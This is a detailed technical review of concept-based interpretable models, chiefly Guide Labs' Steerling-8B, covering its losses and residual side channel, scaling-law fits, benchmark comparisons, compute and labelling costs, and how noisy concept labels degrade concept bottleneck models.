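The first part, $\hat k$, is the sum of 33,732 vectors, one for each named concept, each multiplied by the predicted probability that its concept is present. The second part, $\hat u$, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 discovered concepts. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Each part makes a separate contribution to every token's score. For each token, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones.

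Training minimises the sum of four losses, which had equal weight in the pretraining runs:

$$L=L_{\text{language}}+L_{\text{concept}}+L_{\text{reconstruction}}+L_{\text{independence}}$$

The language loss penalises wrong predictions of tokens. The concept loss penalises wrong predictions of the named concepts, but the labels only say that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. If $k_t$ is its probability at token $t$, the loss therefore compares the label with the probability that it occurs at least once:

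$$k_{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_t)$$

If a concept has a probability of 0.1 at each of 20 tokens, its probability for the whole passage is 0.88. The loss can therefore be low even if the model does not clearly identify where the concept occurs.

The reconstruction loss pushes $\hat u$ towards what is left of the hidden state after subtracting the vectors of the concepts that are actually present. If $\hat u$ matched this remainder exactly and the named concepts were all correct, the residual would be zero. The independence loss penalises correlations between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$, so that the discovered concepts do not duplicate the named ones. It detects only linear relationships, so it can keep the contributions of $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ to the output scores uncorrelated, but the two may still share information.

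The language and concept losses shape the hidden state, while the reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the part of the network that computes the discovered concepts. In this respect Steerling resembles a network with an added concept loss more than a strict bottleneck, and there is little theoretical reason to expect such a design to reduce accuracy much.

### What the residual does

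The three parts always add up to the original hidden state, because the residual is defined as the difference between that state and the other two parts. Splitting the state and adding it up again doesn't change the finished model's prediction, so only training, not the architecture, forces the model to use concepts. It does so through the losses and two other measures. Dropout switches off parts of the residual at random, and training sometimes replaces the predicted named concepts with the true ones so that the output layer learns to use correct values.

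Guide Labs tested a model without the residual, using a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone (the network without its concept module). Its language loss was higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation from four options, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Since guessing gives 0.25, the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. Guide Labs kept the residual because removing it hurt performance so much, and because nobody knew how the effect would change at larger scale.

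This test comes closest to measuring a real bottleneck in a general language model, though the discovered concepts remain as a side channel. To save memory, Guide Labs builds the vectors of all the discovered concepts from 256 basic directions, so $\hat u$ can vary in at most 256 dimensions, while the hidden state in this test had 2,304. Without the residual, the model loses access to most of the other dimensions, which may explain part of the penalty. A test with unrestricted vectors and no residual would show how much.

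In an earlier paper, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described a version of the design with no residual. They compared it with opaque models at three sizes, in both an autoregressive and a diffusion family, and found that average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same throughout training. They called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small constant overhead. This result is hard to reconcile with the June ablation unless the details of the discovered concepts make a large difference.

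For the 8-billion-parameter model, Guide Labs reports a "concept contribution" of 0.876. For the token scores, this is

$$\frac{|\text{named}|+|\text{discovered}|}{|\text{named}|+|\text{discovered}|+|\text{residual}|}$$

averaged over predictions. The figure includes discovered concepts, which are part of the side channel. It therefore doesn't show how much of a prediction depends on the 33,732 concepts that people can look up. The absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 91 percent, although the residual accounts for the entire net score. Debot and Marra's test of how often predictions change without the side channel would be more informative.

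Another ablation shows that the usual performance measures are a poor guide to the quality of the concepts. When the rate of substituting true concepts fell to zero during pretraining, the language loss and benchmark scores stayed the same, but the tokens that each concept's vector favoured matched the concept's name much less well. A language model rated the match at about 2.6 instead of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5.

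### Four families at equal compute

Guide Labs trained four families of models on the same data to find out whether the concept module makes models worse as they grow. Two families were autoregressive models, which predict one token at a time from the text before it, and two were diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens within blocks of 64. Each type had one opaque family and one with the concept module.

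A fixed budget of arithmetic operations can go into a large model that sees little text or a small model that sees a lot. For each budget $C$, Guide Labs trained four to six sizes and fitted a parabola to the loss as a function of the logarithm of size. The lowest point of the parabola gives the best size $P^*$ and the loss $L^*$ at that size. Two power laws then describe how these change with the budget:

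$$P^*(C)\propto C^{\alpha_P},\qquad L^*(C)\propto C^{\alpha_L}$$

A further fit uses all the models at once, with $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

$$L(P,D)=L_\infty+\frac{A_P}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The table gives the estimates, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses.

| Family | Size exponent $\alpha_P$ | Loss exponent $\alpha_L$ | Remaining loss $L_\infty$ |
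|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, opaque | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.522 to 1.928) |
| Autoregressive, concepts | 0.621 (0.571 to 0.707) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.613 to 1.356) |
| Diffusion, opaque | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.950 to 2.839) |
| Diffusion, concepts | 0.503 (0.442 to 0.598) | −0.072 (−0.074 to −0.070) | 1.942 (1.002 to 2.101) |

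The size exponent measures how quickly the best model's size grows with the compute budget. With ten times the compute, the best opaque autoregressive model is 3.4 times larger, and the best one with concepts is 4.2 times larger. The loss exponent is more relevant to accuracy. It is steeper with the concept module for both autoregressive and diffusion models, so the concept models catch up as compute increases. With every tenfold increase in compute, the ratio of their loss to the opaque models' loss falls by about 2 percent for the autoregressive models and about 4 percent for the diffusion models.

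How far behind the concept models start is harder to say, because Guide Labs plots the losses but does not list them. The families share two compute budgets, $10^{19}$ and $3\times10^{19}$ operations, and have nearly the same third budget, about $10^{20}$. For diffusion models at $10^{20}$ operations, Guide Labs' power law implies a loss of about 3.6 with concepts, while the opaque models on its plot reach roughly 3.4. The gap of about 0.2 is a rough estimate. It would mean about 22 percent higher perplexity with concepts, and an opaque model could reach the same loss with around a third of the compute.

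### Whether the offset is small and fixed

Guide Labs concludes that the module causes a "small, fixed" offset in the exponents for each type of model, not a penalty that grows with scale. The finding that the gap did not grow within the tested range seems sound, but the rest of the claim is weaker.

When two models' scaling exponents differ by a fixed amount, their losses fall at different rates, so the gap between those losses changes as compute increases. Each offset is a single estimate based on four compute budgets, which is not enough data to tell whether it stays the same at larger scale.

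The size exponent also moves in opposite directions when concepts are added, up by 0.093 for the autoregressive models and down by 0.129 for the diffusion models. The drop may be noise, because the intervals for diffusion models with and without concepts overlap. Its direction is also uncertain, because an appendix's text gives the exponent for diffusion models with concepts as 0.686, while the tables give 0.503. If 0.686 were correct, the exponent would have gone up for both kinds of model.

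The estimates of the remaining loss are another reason for caution. Taken at face value, they imply that with unlimited resources, concept models would reach a loss about 0.7 lower than opaque ones. That is more than three times the gap estimated above, and in the opposite direction. Nothing about the concept module explains such an advantage, yet for the autoregressive models, the intervals for the two versions don't overlap. The intervals must therefore leave out some important source of error.

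Guide Labs identifies the concept module's shrinking share of the parameters as a likely reason the gap narrows with scale. The list of concepts is the same for all sizes, so the module makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4 percent at 8 billion. The smallest concept models do unusually badly for their compute, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. This effect must fade once the module's share is close to zero.

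The largest listed compute budget is only 17 times the smallest for the opaque models and 31 times the smallest for the concept models, although Guide Labs describes its experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets.

The 8-billion-parameter model's final loss was 2.72. The formula with a remaining loss had predicted 2.61 from the small models, while the simple power law had predicted 2.25. The first forecast is fairly good for such a large extrapolation, especially since the larger model also had a different mix of training data. This result shows that a concept model's loss is predictable, but it doesn't show that the loss matches an opaque model's.

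To measure how much the concept module adds to the loss, Guide Labs would have to train an opaque 8-billion-parameter model on the same data, and it has not reported one. The fitted scaling curves can't replace that comparison because they disagree. One estimates that the loss of opaque diffusion models can't fall below 2.658, so an opaque model of the same size would end up close to Steerling's 2.72 or above it, and the module would add almost nothing. Extending the opaque models' simple power law from a loss of 3.4 instead gives about 2.4, which would mean the module adds about 0.3.

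### Steerling-8B and its peers

Without a matching model that lacks the concept layer, Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which it estimates used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling. Steerling's average accuracy on seven benchmarks is 51.6 percent, and the other models' averages range from 48.2 to 67.3 percent. The last column excludes the two benchmarks of mathematical problems, GSM8K and Math.

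| Model | All seven benchmarks | Five without mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |

Steerling scores about 6 points below the average of the six. It leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of mathematics, and ranks last on the other five benchmarks. Most of its mathematical ability comes from a final stage of training on 150 billion tokens, which included a good deal of mathematics and raised its GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4 percent. LLaMA2 and DeepSeek scored 13.1 and 17.4 percent on that test.

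The comparison shows that a model with a concept module can be roughly as capable as opaque models from 2023 and 2024. It can't isolate the module's effect on the scores, because Steerling's lower scores could come from its smaller budget, and its higher ones from newer and better filtered data. The other models' scores come from reports by their developers, who may have used different test procedures.

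Some of Steerling's weaknesses also came from training choices unrelated to concepts. During pretraining, Guide Labs gradually increased the share of masked tokens because this had worked slightly better than the alternative in small tests. In the full run, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by roughly a quarter. Returning to uniform masking and using a better mix of data in the final stage raised them from 29.8 to 46.4 percent. An opaque model trained with the same schedule might have had the same problem. The drop also shows that a training choice that is harmless in a small model can damage a large one.

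The 8-billion-parameter model offers one matched comparison, but only for steering, not for the module as a whole. After pretraining, steering the model through its concepts worked poorly, and about a third of the concepts never became active however strongly the experimenters pushed them. Guide Labs then ran the same 10-billion-token training stage with and without short phases that teach the model to respond to steering. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same, at 51.9 percent with these phases and 52.0 percent without them.

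The benefit is still modest. After the full final stage, steered text scored 1.15 out of 2 on a combined rating of how well it expressed the concept and how well it read. Prompting the earlier version of the model with the concept's name and description scored 1.16.

### How the concepts themselves change with scale

Guide Labs' measures suggest that the small models did not keep their accuracy by relying less on their concepts as they grew. As compute increased, the models predicted the labels of named concepts better, the named and discovered parts overlapped less, the concept contribution rose, and the concepts' vectors matched their names more closely. Compute explained between 50 and 73 percent of the variation in these measures.

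At 8 billion parameters, the overlap between the two parts was smaller than the fits had predicted. The concept contribution was 0.876 (predicted 0.919), and the match with the names was 3.77 (predicted 3.87). Both predictions were close enough to count as successful, but the shortfalls suggest that improvement slows as models grow. None of the four measures detects leakage.

Guide Labs' follow-up, *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (August 2026), separates the effects of model size and data. It fits each measure with a formula that has separate terms for parameters and training tokens, like the one that gave the remaining loss. Larger models were mainly better at recognising concepts and keeping the named and discovered parts separate, while more data mainly improved the match between the concepts' vectors and their names. The formula explained 62 to 94 percent of the variation, compared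 with 49 to 75 percent for compute alone, though its two extra adjustable numbers would improve the fit somewhat in any case. The different effects of size and data make sense, because a larger hidden state has more room for tens of thousands of concepts, and more text provides more examples of what each one means.

If the pattern holds, developers with a fixed budget would have to choose between a larger model trained on less text, which would recognise concepts more reliably, and a smaller model trained on more text, whose concepts would better match their names. The follow-up adds no new results on the language loss, so it is still unclear how much accuracy either choice would lose.

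It is also unclear how general these improvements are. In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues tested the version without a residual and found that the ability to detect concepts and the degree to which each concept favoured a small set of tokens both stayed flat across model sizes. Their tests used a different design and different measures, so they don't contradict the later results, but they suggest that larger models don't automatically learn better concepts.

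## Counting the extra computation

When Guide Labs compared models at equal compute, it counted the concept module's operations toward each concept model's total, so any gap in loss already includes the effect of that extra computation. Counting them separately shows how many operations the module adds and how that number changes with model size and the number of concepts.

A strict bottleneck for images can reduce computation. Inception-v3 computes 2,048 features for each photograph, so an ordinary last layer for 200 bird species has about 410,000 weights. Predicting 112 attributes from the features and then the species from the attributes takes about 252,000 weights. Whitening and the concept module add operations to an otherwise unchanged network, and how many depends on the design.

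### Whitening one layer

Chen and colleagues treat every position in every photograph of a batch as one row of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the layer's number of channels. The module first subtracts each channel's mean from the $b$ rows and computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a $d\times d$ table of how each pair of channels varies together. This takes about $bd^2$ multiplications, as many as an ordinary dense layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs applied to the same rows.

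The module then needs a matrix that removes the correlations, namely $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. An exact calculation would require the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, so Chen and colleagues approximate it with Newton's iterations. In their standard form, these start from the identity matrix, after a rescaling of $\Sigma$, and repeat

$$P_{k+1}=\tfrac12\left(3P_k-P_k^3\,\Sigma\right)$$

For a single channel with variance 0.25, the correct value is 2, and successive iterations give 1.375, 1.74, 1.95 and 1.998. With $d$ channels, each iteration takes three multiplications of $d\times d$ matrices, or about $3d^3$ operations. Finally, the module multiplies the result by the rotation matrix $Q$ and applies the product to every row.

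The rotation changes only once every 20 batches. The training procedure runs a batch of example pictures for each concept through the network and stores their average whitened values, with a minus sign, in a matrix $G$. It then makes a Cayley-transform update with step size $\eta$:

$$A=GQ^{\top}-QG^{\top},\qquad Q\leftarrow\left(I+\tfrac{\eta}{2}A\right)^{-1}\left(I-\tfrac{\eta}{2}A\right)Q$$

Swapping the rows and columns of $A$ only reverses its sign, so the axes stay perpendicular after the update. Each update also includes a search for a good step size. According to Chen and colleagues, the whole update usually takes fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 matrix inversions.

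Multiplying or inverting $d\times d$ matrices takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, about $d/b$ times the $bd^2$ operations in the dense layer. ResNet18's 16th layer has $d = 512$ channels and a 7-by-7 grid of positions, so a batch of 256 photographs would supply $b = 12{,}544$ rows. Each multiplication or inversion would then take about 4 percent as much computation as a dense layer. Assuming five Newton iterations, the whole module takes about as much computation as 2.7 dense layers, which is less than a third of one of the network's 512-channel convolutions and about 2 percent of the entire network.

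Processing the concept images can take more computation than the matrix operations. In the published algorithm, the batch for each concept is as large as an ordinary training batch but needs only a forward pass as far as the whitened layer. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so the 20 training batches between rotation updates take about as much computation as 60 forward passes. Three concepts add at most three more, or 5 percent. With 112 concepts, as in the bird data, the same procedure could nearly triple the computation needed for training, unless it used smaller concept batches or updated the rotation less often.

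Chen and colleagues report no significant slowdown compared with ordinary batch normalisation, but give no timings alongside that claim. The claim is plausible for the handful of concepts they used at once, but it shouldn't be extended to long lists of concepts.

Widening a layer from 512 to 4,096 channels multiplies the operations needed for a matrix inversion by $8^3$, or 512. It multiplies the dense layer's operations by 64 for the same number of rows, so inversion becomes eight times as large relative to the dense layer. Language models also have many rows per batch, which reduces this ratio. Steerling-8B's pretraining used 5.2 million tokens per step on 320 processors, or 16,384 tokens each. Even if every processor computed its own whitening matrix, whitening one layer of such a model would add a little over 1 percent to the model's operations, not counting the concept examples. Whitening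 all 32 layers would add roughly 40 percent. The percentage increase in running time could be larger, because graphics processors usually invert matrices less efficiently than they multiply them.

### The concept module's operations per token

Guide Labs gives a formula for the number of operations that one token requires during training:

$$M=\underbrace{6P+12LdN}_{\text{backbone}}+\underbrace{6\,(2dn)}_{\text{named concepts}}+\underbrace{6\,(2dR+Rm)}_{\text{discovered concepts}}$$

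The backbone has $P$ parameters, $L$ layers and a hidden state of $d$ numbers, and it reads sequences of $N$ tokens. Each parameter requires two operations on the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and four on the backward pass, which gives the factor of 6. The term $12LdN$ is for attention, in which tokens exchange information. The module scores $n$ named concepts with one $d\times n$ matrix and adds up their vectors with another. For the $m$ discovered concepts, it uses a smaller space of $R$ dimensions.

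Steerling-8B has 32 layers, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and sequences of 4,096 tokens. With 33,732 named concepts, 101,196 discovered ones and $R=256$, the formula gives

$$\begin{aligned}2dn&=276.3\text{ million}\\ 2dR&=2.1\text{ million}\\ Rm&=25.9\text{ million}\end{aligned}$$

The formula gives the module about 304 million parameters, and multiplying by 6 gives 1.8 billion operations per token. The backbone takes about 54.4 billion, so the module adds 3.4 percent. Over 1.35 trillion tokens, the backbone and module together take $7.6\times10^{22}$ operations, which agrees with the figure Guide Labs reports for the whole run. The module's actual parameter count is probably closer to 330 million, because the totals listed for the smaller models include a second $R\times m$ matrix that the formula leaves out.

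The same formula gives a very different answer for small models:

| Backbone parameters | Width $d$ | Module's share of all parameters | Extra operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 320 | 89% | 191% |
| 87 million | 768 | 55% | 52% |
| 1.5 billion | 2,304 | 12% | 10% |
| 8 billion | 4,096 | 4% | 3.4% |

At the smallest size, which Guide Labs calls its 10M model, the module nearly triples the computation per token. At 8 billion parameters, the relative overhead is smaller than that of many routine engineering choices, so testing the method only on small models would make it seem far too computationally demanding.

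Much of the reduction in computation comes from the 256-dimensional space for discovered concepts. If the matrices that score these concepts and add up their vectors were full-width, the overhead at 8 billion parameters would be about 12 percent instead of 3.4 percent. Guide Labs tested full-width vectors on a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone and found no difference in language performance. But the concept contribution was about 0.90 with full-width vectors and 0.80 with compressed ones, so the compressed version relied more on the residual.

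The choice of backbone could have added far more computation than the concept module. Guide Labs chose diffusion partly for interpretability, because a model trained on masked text learns what a missing token means, which provides a baseline for measuring the influence of each input token. An existing method, block diffusion, trains on a noisy and a clean copy of every sequence, which roughly doubles the computation. Guide Labs dropped the clean copy, which would have added about 30 times as many operations as the concept module does.

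Operation counts also leave out memory use. The module computes 134,928 concept scores for every token. Storing all the scores for 16,384 tokens at once, at two bytes per score, would take about 4.4 gigabytes.

### If the library grows with the model

The backbone's parameters grow roughly with $Ld^2$ and the module's with $dn$, so the module's relative overhead is proportional to $n/(Ld)$. This overhead shrinks as the backbone grows if the library stays the same size. But there is no obvious reason to keep the library fixed, since a more capable model presumably makes distinctions that 33,732 names don't cover.

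In a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, 126 layers and a hidden state of 16,384 numbers, the module would add about 0.3 percent to the model's operations with the present library. If the numbers of named and discovered concepts grew in proportion to the model's width, to about 135,000 and 405,000, it would add 1.1 percent. If they grew in proportion to the parameters, to about 1.7 million and 5.1 million, it would add 14 percent.

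The last case is plausible because Guide Labs says it aims for a vocabulary of millions of concepts. An 8-billion-parameter model with one million named and three million discovered concepts would need almost twice as many operations as an opaque one. The claim that the overhead vanishes with scale therefore holds only if the concept library grows more slowly than the backbone.

The formula includes the computation for adding up the vectors of all the named concepts, but the finished model uses only the 32 strongest for each token. Skipping the others would limit the growth in computation, cutting the amount needed for named concepts by nearly half. The model would still have to score every concept to find the strongest, unless it first narrowed the search to a few groups. Compressing the named concepts' vectors as well would reduce computation further, but it might make related concepts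 harder to tell apart.

### Reported training times

Sun and colleagues say that training their text classifiers, or their text generator based on Llama3-8B, takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning. One would expect this from the operation counts, because the classifiers have at most 476 concepts, the generator has at most 14, and the additional classifier that keeps concept information out of the side channel is a single linear layer. These times are good evidence that a short concept list adds little training time, but they can't show how much a long one would add.

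Labelling the concepts took much longer with a language model than with a sentence-embedding model. The embedding method turns each text and each concept description into a list of numbers, then scores every pair with a simple product. Sun and colleagues needed about 1.6 hours to do this for the largest datasets, which have 560,000 training texts each. The language model took 8.8 hours to judge the concepts for 1,000 texts. At that rate, 560,000 texts would take almost seven months.

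The difference arises because the embedding model processes each text once, whereas the language model is queried separately for every combination of text and concept. For the encyclopedia dataset, that would mean about 267 million queries. A method that takes little computation to train can therefore still be impractical if generating its labels takes too much.

Constraints on a network's derivatives slow down every training step. Guide Labs points out that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, so it poorly predicts the effect of larger changes unless the network responds almost linearly, and ordinary training doesn't encourage near-linear responses. A penalty on the gradient can encourage them, but training must then differentiate the gradient itself.

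If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, an ordinary training step takes about three. With a gradient penalty, the forward pass and calculating the input gradient take about one unit each, and differentiating both takes about four more. The total is about six units, twice that of an ordinary step, and the processor must also store intermediate values from both calculations. Penalties on the size of the weights, such as those that make a last layer sparse, need only a few operations per weight, which is negligible by comparison.

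### The machine cost of labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs labelled 1.5 trillion tokens, divided into about 11 billion passages. It first had a 24-billion-parameter language model write free-form tags for a sample of 44 million passages, and turned these tags into the concept library. It then trained a much smaller annotator, built on a 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model, to assign the concepts to the rest of the text.

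A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and token, so running the annotator over the corpus takes roughly

$$2\times(0.6\times10^9)\times(1.5\times10^{12})=1.8\times10^{21}$$

operations, or 2.4 percent of what it took to train Steerling-8B. Comparing each passage with all the concepts adds less than a thousandth of that, because the annotator does so once per passage and not once per token.

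If each request took about 500 tokens, counting the instructions, the passage and the tags, the larger model needed about $1.1\times10^{21}$ operations to label the sample of 44 million passages. Labeling all 11 billion would have taken $2.6\times10^{23}$, more than three times the computation used to train Steerling-8B. Training a small annotator was therefore essential, although its labels are less accurate than the larger model's.

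Converting operations into hours is less certain. Steerling-8B's pretraining took about 161,000 hours on A100 processors. If the annotator used the processors as efficiently as pretraining did, labelling the corpus would take about 4,300 hours, or 3 percent of the pretraining time. Sun and colleagues' embedding model labelled about 350,000 texts an hour. At that speed, 11 billion passages would take over 31,000 hours, or about 20 percent of the pretraining time. Sun and colleagues were not trying to process a trillion tokens, and their hardware and text lengths may have differed, so the lower estimate is more realistic for a well-optimised system.

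Labelling is a one-off cost for each corpus. Several models can share the labels, and training on the same text twice doesn't require labelling it twice. For a model that reads each labelled passage once, the cost of the annotator relative to training is approximately

$$\frac{2a}{6P}=\frac{a}{3P}$$

where $a$ is the annotator's number of parameters. This is 2.5 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model, but 100 percent for a model with 200 million parameters. Labelling, like the concept module, is therefore relatively expensive in small experiments and cheap in large ones, provided that a larger library doesn't require a larger annotator.

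Design experiments are another one-time use of computation. Guide Labs tested five changes to the concept module with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, on up to 30 billion tokens each. These runs took about $1.9\times10^{21}$ operations in total, nearly as many as the module added to the training of the 8-billion-parameter model. A team that adopted the same settings could avoid most of this computation.

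The final training stage also included four passes through about 400 million tokens to make the model respond to steering. These passes totaled 1.6 billion tokens, about 1 percent of that stage and 0.1 percent of all training. They needed labels for individual tokens, which are more detailed than the passage labels used elsewhere.

Labeling the sample, labeling the corpus and running the module together take about 7 percent of the computation needed to train an opaque model of the same size. This estimate excludes the design experiments, repeated attempts at building the library and any human work.

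### Running the finished model

Whitening doesn't have to add any computation once the network is trained. Chen and colleagues average the means and whitening matrices from the training batches, so the module is a fixed linear operation in the finished network. In networks such as ResNet18, the whitened layer directly follows a convolution, which is also linear, so a developer can merge the two into one convolution of the original size whose output axes still represent the concepts.

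Steerling's concept module adds about 0.6 billion operations to each token's forward pass, again 3.4 percent. But because the residual restores the original hidden state, a developer could switch the module off and get the same text. Steering towards a concept doesn't require the module either, only the concept's stored vector, which the model adds to the hidden state in earlier layers. The module has to run only when someone wants to see which concepts are active.

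In the earlier design without a residual, the output layer receives only the sum of the concept vectors, so the module must run for every token. A strict bottleneck for images must also run its concept layer for every image, but that layer is usually a tiny part of the network.

Reading the concepts' contributions to an answer takes little extra computation once the module has run. Tracing the answer back to the input tokens takes much more. Guide Labs does this with integrated gradients, which moves the input step by step from masked tokens to the real ones and computes a gradient at each step. With 50 steps, an explanation would take about as much computation as 100 forward passes. The method takes the same amount of computation on opaque models, although most of them have no trained equivalent of a masked token to start from.

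## Where concept lists and labels come from, and how errors in them matter

The operation counts leave out most of the work people do before training, which is choosing the concepts and labelling the examples. Koh and colleagues call the need for labels a drawback of concept bottleneck models, and much of the later research on concept lists is meant to reduce that need.

### Experts and crowd workers

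The knee x-rays need only ten concepts, which clinicians already use. Labelling 36,369 x-rays still takes about 364,000 judgements, or 500 hours of a radiologist's time at five seconds each. The bird attributes require less training to judge, but there are many more of them. Crowd workers recorded 312 yes/no attributes for each of the 11,788 photographs, nearly 3.7 million values in all, many of them wrong.

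Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, which is an easy way to remove random errors. If workers get 20 percent of values wrong at random, a vote among 30 photographs gives the wrong value less than once in a thousand times. If they get 40 percent wrong, it gives the wrong value about once in seven. But a vote doesn't help when most workers make the same mistake, such as taking dark brown for black. It also relies on knowing that birds of a species look alike. The same can't be assumed of knees with the same grade of arthritis, so a vote among those patients couldn't correct the knee labels.

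### Lists written by language models

Writing the concept list is the easiest part to automate. LaBo ("Language in a Bottle"), which Yang and others introduced in 2023, gets its concepts from a language model and their scores from CLIP, so nobody has to label images with concepts. The label-free bottleneck does the same, but LaBo computes the answer directly from CLIP's scores.

A person should still check generated concept lists. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* notes that they can contain concepts that are irrelevant or impossible to see in a photograph, and that these can still affect a model's decisions. The lists can have up to ten thousand entries. At five seconds per entry, a bird expert would need about two working days to check a list that long, which is far less work than labelling photographs but more than writing down ten clinical signs.

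### A list from Wikipedia's categories

An ontology is a catalogue of concepts that records how they relate to each other, for example that pubs are a type of nightlife. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, searched the category graph of the English Wikipedia for 100 concepts and built them into a small language model with six layers. To find the direction for a concept, they ran a text representing it, such as its name, through the model's lower layers. If the rows of $M$ are these directions, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is the hidden state for a new text, the concept values are $Mh$. The inserted layer then passes on

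$$M^{+}Mh$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$. This is the part of $h$ that can be rebuilt from the concept values. The hidden state has 384 dimensions, so 100 concepts discard at least 284 of them. Bidusa and Markovitch then trained the layers above to imitate the original model, which took between five and eight hours on one graphics processor.

Their search starts at the top of the category graph and favours concepts that spread the texts out. For a concept $c$ with direction $\hat c$, the spread $V(c)$ is the variance of $\hat c\cdot h$ over a collection of texts. A subcategory $s$ joins the list if its gain

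$$V(s)-V(c)$$

exceeds a threshold, which the search lowers if it runs out of candidates.

The models with concept layers, which need no concept labels, were within 0.4 percentage points of the original model's accuracy on news items, Yelp reviews and encyclopedia entries. They gave the same answer as the original for 93 to 99 percent of texts. But Bidusa and Markovitch did not compare their concepts with 100 random directions, which might have preserved accuracy about as well.

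The lists give some reason for doubt. About 40 of the 100 concepts for news concern sport, including "Sports venue logos" and "Kite festivals". The list for Yelp reviews has sensible entries such as "Pubs" and "Vegetarian cuisine", but also "Antarctica", "Veto" and "Potato museums". Bidusa and Markovitch describe the noise in this list as minimal, but ran no human study. The search only measures how well a direction separates reviews, so a direction can score well without separating them by the concept it is named after.

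### How well machine labels match human ones

When a concept list already exists, researchers can measure the quality of machine labels directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared machine labels with existing reliable labels, which it calls expert annotations, on three datasets of computer-generated coloured solids, celebrity photographs, and the birds. It tested three labellers: CLIP; LLaVA, which answers questions about images; and Grounding DINO, which looks for a described object and draws a box around it.

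Grounding DINO did best on the birds, with a precision of 97 percent and a recall (the share of the concepts present that it found) of 90 percent, while CLIP reached only 53 and 58 percent. LLaVA did best on the celebrities, with 69 and 67 percent. CLIP did best on the coloured solids, but with only 32 and 30 percent. People can label these solids easily, so how easy a concept is for a person seems a poor guide to whether a model will label it correctly. The study suggests that synthetic images are too unlike the labellers' training data.

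The detector's result for the birds may overstate its accuracy. If the detector checked only for features proposed for each bird's true species, as it does in VLG-CBM, it would have had few chances to mark an absent attribute as present.

The study then trained bottlenecks on each kind of label, using the same concept list throughout. The task score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Both the task score and the concept score have a maximum of 1.

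| Labels | Solids, task | Solids, concepts | Celebrities, task | Celebrities, concepts | Birds, task | Birds, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| CLIP, label-free method | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| CLIP, LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

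The concept score is based on how often a model ranks an example with the concept above one without it. Guessing would normally give 0.5 on this kind of measure, so the many lower values suggest that the scores were rescaled. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the values. The dataset's own labels gave the best concepts every time, but the label-free method, for example, identified bird species almost as well. LaBo's low score on the birds probably has a different cause, since it was the only method that didn't use a network already trained on birds.

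Panousis and Marcos found a similar pattern on SUN, a collection of 14,340 photographs of scenes with 102 attributes. A model that relied on CLIP for its concepts classified 62.0 percent of scenes correctly, compared with 56.4 percent for one trained on human labels. But only 13 percent of the concepts it used were right, compared with 35 percent for the model trained on human labels, so choosing between the two by accuracy would favor the one with worse explanations.

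All these labellers date from 2024 or earlier, and current models would probably do much better. The more lasting result is that task accuracy doesn't reveal bad labels, so a team using machine labels needs some human labels to check them against.

### What wrong labels do to a bottleneck

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage from label errors by flipping each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability. They then trained ordinary bottlenecks on the birds and on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs. The table gives percentages of correct predictions. The column for corrected concepts shows the percentage of birds the model named correctly after the researchers replaced all its concept values with the true ones.

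| Labels flipped | Birds, concepts | Birds, species | Birds, species with corrected concepts | Animals, concepts | Animals, species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 | 74.3 | 99.8 | 78.5 | 86.5 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.4 | 95.7 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 53.1 | 75.3 | 41.9 |

Flipping even 10 percent of the labels reduced accuracy on the bird dataset by 16.6 points, much more than the gap between bottleneck and opaque models trained on clean labels. Opaque models don't use concept labels, so errors in those labels add to the accuracy lost through the interpretability constraint. Wrong species labels did much less damage, and flipping only the concept labels lowered accuracy almost as much as corrupting both kinds.

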